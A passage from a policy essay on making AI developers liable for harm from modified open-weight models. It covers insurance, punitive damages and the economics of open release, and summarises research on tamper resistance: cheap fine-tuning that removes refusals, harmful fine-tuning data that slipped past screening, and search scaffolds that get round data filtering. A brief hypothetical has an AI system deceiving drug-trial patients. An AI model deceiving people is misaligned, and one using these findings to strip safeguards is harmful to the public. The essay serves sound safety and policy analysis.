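Trout would therefore require cover only for catastrophic risks, and would design the requirement so that the main developers formed a specialist insurer, preferably one they owned jointly. A broad requirement that companies could meet with any cheap policy would be much less effective. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and has a commercial interest in such requirements, although it did not fund the research.

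### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Insurers were pulling back from AI while these proposals were appearing. In October, Insurance Journal (2025) carried a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 15% of the $2 billion in the earlier example. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models, according to PYMNTS.

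OpenAI also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive sets money aside, but it doesn't bring in an outside inspector or share the risk with anyone else. Trout would bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

A year later, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also disclosed uncapped indemnities, and its insurance had not paid all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

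#### Exclusions

Most businesses' insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Insurers are now narrowing that cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal (2026) lists three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work, the part a company selling a modified model might need most.

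Insurers can choose whether to use this wording. In July 2026 more of them were asking state regulators for permission to use it, but nobody yet knew how many would. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion that removes almost any use or development of AI from several kinds of professional and management cover.

By September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market with no clear standard. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading and most clients hadn't checked their policies. Some insurers may charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them, because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to a business that uses it every day. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls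 for the government to help a market for such coverage develop.

New companies are trying to fill the gap. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It had just raised $10 million. That might be enough to cover an agent that sends the wrong invoices, but not a catastrophe.

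#### Whether a policy would cover someone else's modification

Whether a developer's insurance covers harm caused by a modified version of its model depends on the wording of the policy. The new standard exclusions apply when an injury arises out of generative AI, so they would still apply if the developer showed that a stranger had altered its model. An older policy that doesn't mention AI might cover the claim, and courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. But Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore have no cover if a retrained copy of its model shut down a power grid, whoever did the retraining.

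Policies also cap the payout for a single error. In Trout's example, a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim faces 50 lawsuits over one data breach. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total because all 50 lawsuits came from the same mistake. A court or insurer could likewise treat one release of weights as a single error, even if copies of the model harmed many people.

A modifier that deliberately builds a tool for attacking hospitals can't insure itself against its own attack. Insurance could make careless modifiers safer but would not restrain malicious ones. A developer could in principle insure against liability for a malicious modifier's actions, much as a reactor operator's policy can cover sabotage.

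### Why open weights are harder to insure

An insurer can monitor a hosted model throughout the policy. It can require the developer to screen fine-tuning data, sample the logs and report suspicious customers. If customers start using the model for hacking, the insurer can demand new safeguards or raise the next premium. The developer can also withdraw the model, which limits further losses.

None of this is possible for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The insurer doesn't know how many copies exist, what people have trained them to do or which tools people have connected to them. It can decline to renew the policy after a year, but the weights will still be available, and a claim over the original release could arrive much later. One flaw in the safeguards may also affect every copy at once, and insurers prefer risks that are unlikely to produce many claims at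 the same time.

Suppose an insurer thinks a hosted model has between a 0.5% and a 1.5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. A fair premium for full cover would be between $10 million and $30 million. If it thinks the chance for an open-weight model is between 0.1% and 5%, the range is $2 million to $100 million. The insurer will probably charge near the top of that range or refuse to insure the model. These percentages are invented, and real insurers would struggle to produce any because, as EconoFact notes, they lack reliable data on AI incidents. Reddy observes in an essay on nuclear insurance that reactor designs were fairly stable and earlier incidents helped insurers estimate the risk, while AI models change quickly and have no record of catastrophes.

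But Shavell's condition is only that the insurer can observe the customer's care, not the whole risk. Most of an open-weight developer's care happens before release, when an insurer can inspect it. The insurer could check what data the developer removed, how hard it tried to break its own safeguards, and whether it released the model in stages. The published file also stays the same, so the insurer can keep testing it with new techniques. Insurance could therefore make an open-weight developer more careful, even if the premium was a rough guess. It would do nothing about a modifier's carelessness unless the modifier had to buy insurance too.

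### Losses too large for any insurer

Money to cover losses above about $20 billion has to come from developers' own assets or another source outside the ordinary insurance market. Writers have proposed three main ways to make developers take account of these larger losses.

#### A cap backed by the state

The government could cap what developers owe and pay the rest itself. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, with its own pricing model and government oversight. The scheme would give victims a payer that is unlikely to go bankrupt, but taxpayers would carry the risk.

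A government guarantee's effect on safety would depend on whether the government charged for it. Suppose the state promised to pay the $900 billion that the developer in the $1 trillion example could not. If the guarantee were free, the developer would still save only $5 million by taking the $20 million precaution. If the state charged the guarantee's expected cost, the precaution would also cut the fee from $90 million to $45 million. The developer would then save $50 million by spending $20 million. Trout has suggested fees of this kind, but a government would need to know that the chance of a catastrophe was 0.01% and not 0.001%, and developers would lobby for the lower figure.

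Weil rejects a nuclear-style liability cap for AI, arguing that a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so nuclear safety doesn't have to depend on liability, but nobody yet has equivalent rules for the most advanced AI.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could compensate the victims. Weil would therefore make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when their models cause smaller, related harms. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive patients into taking part, and some might fall ill. The company would compensate the patients and also pay punitive damages, because the deception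 suggested that the system could have done something far worse.

Weil gives the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

S is the punitive award to one victim. N is the expected harm that no one could compensate, estimated from what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. C<sub>P</sub> is that victim's ordinary compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the company should have expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. E<sub>P</sub> is high if precautions against that injury would also greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of the same measure across all the compensable harms.

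In the $1 trillion example, the developer can't pay $900 billion of the loss, and the catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of happening, so N is 0.01% of $900 billion, or $90 million. Suppose the developer should also have expected its model to cause $30 million of smaller harms, and a hospital suffers $10 million of them. If the hospital's injury is related to the catastrophic risk to an average degree, the hospital receives a third of N, or $30 million, in punitive damages on top of its $10 million in compensation. If the relationship is half as strong, the punitive damages are $15 million. Over all the smaller harms, the developer should expect to pay about $90 million in punitive damages. Halving the risk of catastrophe would save it $45 million, so it would take the $20 million precaution.

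The method works only if there are enough small accidents for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 such warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only 10, the limit is 10 times that loss. If the largest insurable loss is $20 billion, those limits are $20 trillion and $200 billion.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that courts should give a lot of weight to how closely the risk of small accidents is related to the risk of catastrophe. This relationship is also the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so, but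 a jury would still have to choose among very uncertain figures.

For modified models, the proposal works only against parties that can pay, and a fine-tuner worth $5 million could not pay a $30 million award. Weil thinks the developer of an open-weight model could plausibly be liable for harm from a somewhat modified copy. N would then have to account for what other people were likely to do with the weights. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil now combines punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase as models gain dangerous capabilities.

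#### Making rivals pay the remainder

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes shared residual liability. If a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other leading companies would have to pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. American bank regulators use a similar formula to set deposit insurance fees, whereas the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums are the same for every reactor.

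If the developer in the example caused $150 billion of harm, it would pay its full $100 billion and its rivals would together owe the other $50 billion. A rival with 40% of the remaining risk would owe $20 billion. Friedman expects companies facing such bills to watch one another, share safety research and perhaps insure one another, as many large American law firms do.

This scheme would give victims more money, but it would not directly change the incentives of the company that caused the harm, which would lose everything it had with or without it. The extra pressure would have to come from rivals, who may have little power over a competitor's decision to publish weights. Under the proposed formula, an open-weight developer could also pay too little, because a company that gives its models away may have little AI revenue even if its models are the easiest to misuse.

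The scheme would not help when a court holds only a modifier liable, because a company outside the group would then owe the unpaid debt. In the earlier example, the victims would still collect no more than $55 million.

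## Whether developer liability would produce models that are harder to tamper with

Supporters of developer liability argue that developers who must pay for harm caused by modified copies of their models would have a reason to invest in tamper resistance. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. The argument works only if developers can achieve enough of it at a reasonable cost.

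### When a developer would pay for protection

In the earlier example, an open-weight model has a 1% chance of leading to $2 billion of harm, so a strictly liable developer expects to pay $20 million. Suppose it could spend $6 million before release to make the safeguards harder to remove. This protection is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of harm to 0.7% or less, which would save the developer at least $6 million in expected payments. Halving the chance would save $10 million, but lowering it to 0.9% would save only $2 million, and the developer would not buy the protection.

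When only weak protection exists, liability affects only the decision to release. The developer expects to pay $20 million if it publishes the weights, so it publishes only if the release is worth more than that to it. With the effective protection, it would pay $16 million in total ($6 million for the protection and $10 million in expected payments). A release worth $18 million to the developer would therefore go ahead only if the effective protection were available.

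The developer's decision also depends on what the protection costs. Even the weak protection would be worth buying at $1 million. But if the effective protection also made the model worse at ordinary work and lost the developer $5 million of business, its total cost would be $11 million, and the developer would not buy it.

### Safeguards added after training

Developers usually make a model safer near the end of its training by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how easily later training undoes this. They gave models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning that cost less than $0.20 raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers graded most harmful from 1.8% to 88.8%.

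Modifiers can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the same data raised it from 0.3% to 16.1%. A developer that wants to reduce its liability therefore needs safeguards that withstand fine-tuning by careless customers as well as malicious ones.

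*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, TAR, that seemed to produce safeguards that resist tampering. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the simulated attacks fail. The paper tested it against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 training steps long. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2%, while models with older safeguards scored between 61% and 66%.

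The protection lowered scores on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also worked much less well for refusals than for restricting knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues argued that developers might already be breaching their duty of reasonable care if criminals could easily customize their models to cause critical harm.

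Later tests were less favourable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack each was supposed to resist. Small changes to the test, such as randomising the order of the training examples, could make the protection fail. The original test of RepNoise had included no such randomness.

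Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far, *TamperBench*, which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they tried many settings and kept the most harmful result, provided that the altered model had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. This limit excluded models too damaged to be of much use to a criminal. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model could be made to score above 0.74.

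Five of the 21 models had extra protection. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model unprotected. But few customers would want the TAR model, because even before tampering it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, against 0.45 for the unprotected model. When Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven protective methods to three models, no method withstood the full set of attacks. Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

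Some methods helped against weaker tampering. After a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful, a method called Booster reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such protection might prevent some accidents by careless modifiers. But against a determined attacker, a developer that spent $6 million on making refusals more durable would probably get something closer to the weak protection in the example.

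### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A modifier cannot uncover knowledge of how to make a pathogen more contagious in a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on potentially dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and for one model a trained classifier then picked out some harmless ones to keep.

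The filtered models still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times the fine-tuning that safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

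Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. If cost is proportional to computation, filtering the data for a model that costs $100 million to train would cost less than $1 million. With the figures in the example, a strictly liable developer would pay that even if filtering lowered the chance of harm only from 1% to 0.95%. This is the best evidence that liability could lead developers to build safer models. But according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering, so the effect of liability would be limited to whatever filtering it made them add.

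#### How much an attacker would have to spend

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that ten thousand training steps cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more, but they think good training data would be harder to get. The data and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, and those covered fairly harmless substitutes for the real information.

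The value of filtering therefore depends on who is likely to cause the harm. A hobbyist would probably give up on restoring the filtered knowledge, but a government or a well-funded terrorist group might not. If half the danger came from people who couldn't assemble the data, filtering might halve the chance of harm, as in the favourable version of the example. But the benefit would shrink if one capable team restored the knowledge and published the result.

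Filtering also seems to suit some hazards better than others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise scientific knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking skill may be hard to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming that developers want their models to learn.

#### The newest results

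In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to strengthen filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

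| Model size | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million parameters | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million parameters | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are large. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of a few hundred research papers, or 0.01% of the text in the model's original training. The method also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. The largest model in the table is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger models.

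Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, where it withstood training on 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured success differently. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions about biological threats. This would matter in court, because a developer could choose the measure that made its model look more secure.

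The developers of Evo 2, a specialised biology model that works with genetic sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers had not established how well such filtering resists tampering in biology models, or how this changes as the models grow. The study trains protein models of several sizes to measure how much computation it takes to restore what filtering removed.

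### What OpenAI learned by attacking its own model

A developer that cannot prevent tampering can still test how dangerous its model would be afterwards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million and used OpenAI's own best training methods.

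The model's refusals fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. Its biology scores rose substantially, both because it no longer refused and because it had become more capable. It still scored below OpenAI's hosted o3 model on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, though it about matched o3 on average in tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. Training for hacking improved its hacking very little, and no version of the model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

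Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Liability would still affect this kind of decision when protection against tampering doesn't work. But the test could have missed some of the danger, because the researchers had limited training data, used simple scaffolds and did not retrain the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

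OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology data sets, but the model's biology scores were about what the researchers would have expected without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect by removing nearly all data on the subject. A court should therefore ask how much a developer filtered out and what the model could do afterwards, and give little credit for filtering alone.

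OpenAI reasoned in part that other companies' open-weight models were already nearly as capable in biology. A developer could similarly argue in court that the attacker would have succeeded with a competitor's model anyway. If judges accepted this, developers would gain little from protecting their own models while a rival's stayed just as easy to alter. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little danger.

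### Why scaffolding gets around these protections

Tamper resistance makes it harder to change a model's weights usefully, but an agent builder doesn't need to change them. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered data answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer. A search tool could supply the same passage. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, made models bad at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

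A model that lacks dangerous knowledge might still find it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably argue that this shouldn't worry us too much, because a person could find the same information without the model. But a capable agent may be able to combine many documents and act on them, which a search engine can't do. Keeping knowledge out of a model is most valuable when that knowledge is hard to find anywhere.

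In the invented figures used earlier to divide the $2 billion, scaffolding alone raised an attack's success rate to 5%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 30%. If the developer could block all fine-tuning, the rate would stay at 5%. But if the scaffold could look up whatever the fine-tuning would have taught, the rate might still rise to nearly 30%. Even removing refusals may not require changing the weights, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate it more cheaply in other ways.

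#### What a developer can do when it hosts the model

A host can guard against both retraining and scaffolding by screening fine-tuning data, monitoring use and closing accounts. It can also test each altered model before deploying it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and let only trusted customers connect the model to a database containing that knowledge.

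Screening the training data and testing the altered model can both miss harmful changes. In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's screening flagged none of 100 harmful training examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when Qi and colleagues asked it to judge them, so better screening was possible. But other data with nothing openly harmful in it passed every filter they tried and still made the model less safe. One altered model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the instructions in a standard safety test, but to 63.3% under conditions that only the modifier would know about.

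A host can keep improving these defenses after release. Suppose monitoring costs $3 million and stops four attacks in ten. It would cut a strictly liable developer's expected payment from $20 million to $12 million, so the developer would pay for it. If attackers then found a way around the monitoring, the developer could change it or withdraw the model. Liability is more likely to improve the safety of hosted models than of open-weight ones, because a host has more ways to respond to it.

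### Which rule would lead to the most investment

The same protection against tampering would benefit a developer differently under strict liability, negligence and a safe harbor. A safe harbor, which Arnold also suggested, shields a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions. Here, the developer would have to pass a test of tamper resistance, and would then owe nothing for harm caused by modified copies.

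The table uses the $6 million protection from the example. For negligence, it assumes that liability is joint and several, that releasing the model was reasonable, and that courts require a precaution only if it prevents more harm than it costs. Under these assumptions, a careless developer expects to pay about $19 million if victims can always prove it was careless.

| Rule | What the developer saves if protection halves the chance of harm | What it saves if protection cuts the chance to 0.9% |
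|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million, so it buys | $2 million, so it does not buy |
| Negligence, with carelessness always proved | About $19 million, so it buys | $0, so it does not buy |
| Negligence, with carelessness proved one time in five | About $3.9 million, so it does not buy | $0, so it does not buy |
| Strict liability with a safe harbor that both protections satisfy | $20 million, so it buys | $20 million, so it buys |

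Negligence liability would give developers the strongest reason to adopt a safeguard when it is cheap and well known, as long as victims could prove that a developer had skipped it. Filtering biological knowledge out of training data may soon be such a safeguard. But once a developer has done what courts expect, negligence liability gives it little reason to look for something better. Under strict liability, a better safeguard would still reduce the damages the developer expects to pay, so research into one could be worthwhile.

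The safe harbor leads to the most spending, but some of that money is wasted. In the bottom right of the table, the developer spends $6 million to prevent only $2 million of expected harm, and the victims lose their claim against the one party that could pay them. A partial safe harbor has the same problem if passing the test reduces the developer's liability by more than about 22%, because the developer would still save money by buying the weak protection. At a 22% reduction, the developer would expect to pay about $14 million in liability plus $6 million for the protection, which equals the $20 million it would expect to pay without protection.

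#### What a good test would require

A safe harbor therefore needs a reliable test, and TAR showed that a developer's own tests can be far too lenient. In their 2024 study of durability, Qi and colleagues suggest making narrower claims, like the ratings for burglar-proof safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover longer attacks or the use of explosives.

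A comparable rating for models could show how much money, data and computation independent testers had used in failed attempts to restore a particular ability. Testers should choose their own methods and also try the model with search tools. They should count an attack as successful only if the altered model remained useful, as Hossain and colleagues did. The rating should expire, because attackers will find better methods.

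On the evidence so far, no method for protecting refusals would merit such a rating against a determined attacker. Data filtering might merit one for specific biological knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. A legislature that wanted to offer a safe harbor now should limit it to hazards from that kind of knowledge and leave the developer liable for everything else.

The Future of Life Institute's Frontier AI Product Liability Act takes the opposite approach. Under this model bill, complying with a regulation or voluntary standard does not by itself defeat liability. Keeping up with the state of the art does not defeat liability either if the AI model falls short of the practices that the bill lists, such as having reasonably robust safeguards.

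This prevents developers from relying on an easy test. But if nobody knows how to make refusals survive fine-tuning, a court could find that a developer's safeguards weren't robust enough even though no competitor had better ones. In that case, the bill would not improve safeguards in the short run. It would give the developer a reason to host the model instead of publishing it, which would reduce whatever benefits open release brings.

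### Whether liability would discourage testing

Liability could also make developers less willing to test how easily people can alter their models. As Ramakrishnan pointed out, a company's own test results can become evidence against it. Suppose victims have a one in five chance of proving that the developer of an untested model was careless, so the developer expects to pay about $3.9 million. If a test shows that the safeguards are easy to remove and the developer releases the model anyway, that chance might rise to four in five and the expected payment to about $15.6 million. A developer that has already decided to release the model would therefore have a financial reason not to run the test.

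Developers of open-weight models seem to have done little of this testing even without strict liability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that they thoroughly tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published a month later, was an exception. If a modified copy of that model hurt someone, the victims could cite the study to show that OpenAI knew the refusals would not last, and OpenAI could cite it to show that it had investigated the danger before release.

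Strict liability reduces this problem because the developer owes the same compensation whatever its files contain. It also makes the test more valuable to the developer, which can use the results to judge whether the release is likely to cost more than it earns. Punitive damages would bring back part of the problem because they depend partly on what the developer knew.

Under a fault-based rule, the best remedy is to make failing to test hurt the developer's case at least as much as a bad result would. In the example, the developer gains nothing by staying ignorant if failing to test also gives victims a four in five chance of winning. The Future of Life Institute's bill moves in this direction through its rules on testing and missing records. Another factor under the bill is whether the developer documented any decision to release a model despite known risks. Some companies might respond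 by discussing those risks only in person, so a legislature may also need to require outside testers who keep their own records.

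## What developer liability would do to the open release of models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An open-weight developer could not have switched off the copies already on other people's computers.

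This loss of control makes open release the hardest case for developer liability. A developer that hosts its model can monitor it, withdraw it, and raise prices to cover expected claims. If the model has a million paying customers and an expected harm of $20 million, charging each customer $20 more would cover it. An open-weight developer earns nothing from most copies. It could sell licences to large companies, but the people most likely to cause harm would not buy them.

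### When a liable developer would withhold a model

Suppose publishing the model in the earlier example would earn the original developer $15 million, mostly by attracting customers to its other products. Other people would gain $100 million, for example by running the model cheaply, studying it or building products on it. The expected harm is still $20 million (a 1% chance of $2 billion).

Society would gain $95 million from this release, but a strictly liable developer would withhold the model because it would earn $15 million and expect to pay $20 million. If other people gained only $2 million, society would lose $3 million from the release, and withholding the model would be right. A strictly liable developer would withhold it in both cases because its own earnings and costs would be the same. With no liability, the developer would publish the model in both cases.

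The right decision also depends on the chance of harm.

| Benefit to other people | A strictly liable developer publishes if the chance of harm is below | Society gains if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.75% | 5.75% |
| $2 million | 0.75% | 0.85% |

When other people gain $100 million, strict liability blocks a worthwhile release whenever the chance of harm is between 0.75% and 5.75%. When they gain $2 million, it does so only between 0.75% and 0.85%. The insurer in the earlier example put an open-weight model's chance of causing the harm at between 0.1% and 5%. Across that range, the developer could expect anything from a $13 million profit to an $85 million loss. Much of the dispute over liability for open models is about the size of these benefits and risks, which nobody has measured well.

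The developer might also host the model instead of shelving it. Suppose hosting would earn it $14 million, bring other people $60 million of benefit and cause $8 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would then host the model, and society would gain $66 million. Liability would cost society $29 million compared with open release, rather than the $95 million it would lose if the developer shelved the model.

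Hosting would still lose some of the benefits of openness. Ramakrishnan notes that outside researchers usually need a model's weights to study how it works internally. Open models may also help people defend computer systems. Ramakrishnan cites the US cybersecurity agency as saying that most security experts think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the same will be true of AI.

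Supporters of strict liability can reply that an activity should pay for the harm it causes. In *Powell v. Fall*, an English case from 1880, the court said that if the profits from a dangerous machine cannot pay for the damage it does, the machine is bad for the public and ought to be suppressed. This reasoning works when profits roughly measure what an activity is worth, but they are a poor measure for a model that the developer gives away. The subsidy discussed earlier could make up for the benefits that profits leave out, but only if officials could estimate what people other than the developer would gain.

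Vaccines are another precedent. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. Congress eventually shielded manufacturers from many claims and set up a fund for injured people, financed by a tax on each dose. Open models have no similar sales to tax because copies are free, but a levy on cloud computing might raise the money.

### Free models and the duty of care

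Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects the idea that giving models away should make developers immune from liability. Choi compares this immunity to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. Under ordinary tort law, a free clinic that carelessly gives a patient the wrong drug can be liable even if it has helped thousands of people. Choi accepts that publishing AI models can be generous and very useful, but argues that developers must still take due care.

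This is a convincing argument against complete immunity, but it doesn't support strict liability. Due care is the negligence standard, so a careful developer would owe nothing, just like a careful clinic. A court could also consider the $100 million of benefits when deciding whether the developer was careless to publish its model.

Product liability normally makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable for a defective product. Ramakrishnan argues that if it covered models released for free, a hobbyist who used one in a free online app might be liable even if the defect came entirely from the original developer. Under negligence, the hobbyist would be liable only for his own carelessness.

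### What open-weight developers have said

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) was that year's most prominent statement by open-weight developers. By August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and open-source bodies such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The letter argues that open weights increase competition, give customers more control and help defenders find security flaws. It acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

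The letter appeared in the same month as the ARCH Act but does not mention liability, so it provides little evidence of how the signatories would respond to having to pay for harm. Many of them sell chips, cloud computing or software, and would profit from cheap models. OpenAI signed the letter, but in October its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open-source models.

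*Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of Drupal, open-source software for building websites, would divide responsibility for AI as it does for Drupal, according to what each party controls. The Drupal project is not responsible if someone uses its software to run a fraudulent website, but it does control how it handles security flaws in its own code.

The essay argues that a government should be able to block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Liability does not formally block a release, but if it makes publishing unprofitable, it can have the same effect without anyone having to produce that evidence.

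According to the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a ban on open-weight models after critics accused the company of wanting one. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or hosted.

*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that open-source developers persuaded California lawmakers to change proposals based on the mistaken assumption that one company could control what happened to its technology after release. Slater thinks the changes preserved openness without abandoning the safety goals, but says this kind of work takes technical and legal expertise.

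### Whether the largest companies would gain

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that had to pay for mistakes made by companies building on its model might compete with them. For example, instead of supplying a company that makes software for hospitals, it might sell hospitals its own agent. It would then control the agent's permissions and keep all the profit.

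The ARCH Act's computing threshold would protect small developers from lawsuits under the Act, but small companies build on weights that large developers publish. If the large developers stopped publishing them, a startup might have to buy access to a hosted model from one of those developers. That could make the market more concentrated even if nobody sued the startup.

A strict liability rule without a computing threshold might instead move open releases to companies that can't compensate victims. In the example, a developer worth $100 billion expects to pay $20 million if it publishes the model. A developer worth $300 million can't lose more than that, so it expects to lose only $3 million and would publish for a $15 million return, as would any developer worth less than $1.5 billion. Compulsory insurance could prevent this, but if insurers refused to cover open-weight models, smaller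 developers could not publish them.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that technology giants can also use open release to entrench their power. A cloud company might publish a free model to sell more computing and take business from smaller companies that charge for theirs. If liability deterred that release, competition might suffer less than if it deterred one from an independent laboratory.

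### Models from foreign developers

Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight AI worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy brief from October 2026. Developers increasingly start with DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen. American open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still have many users.

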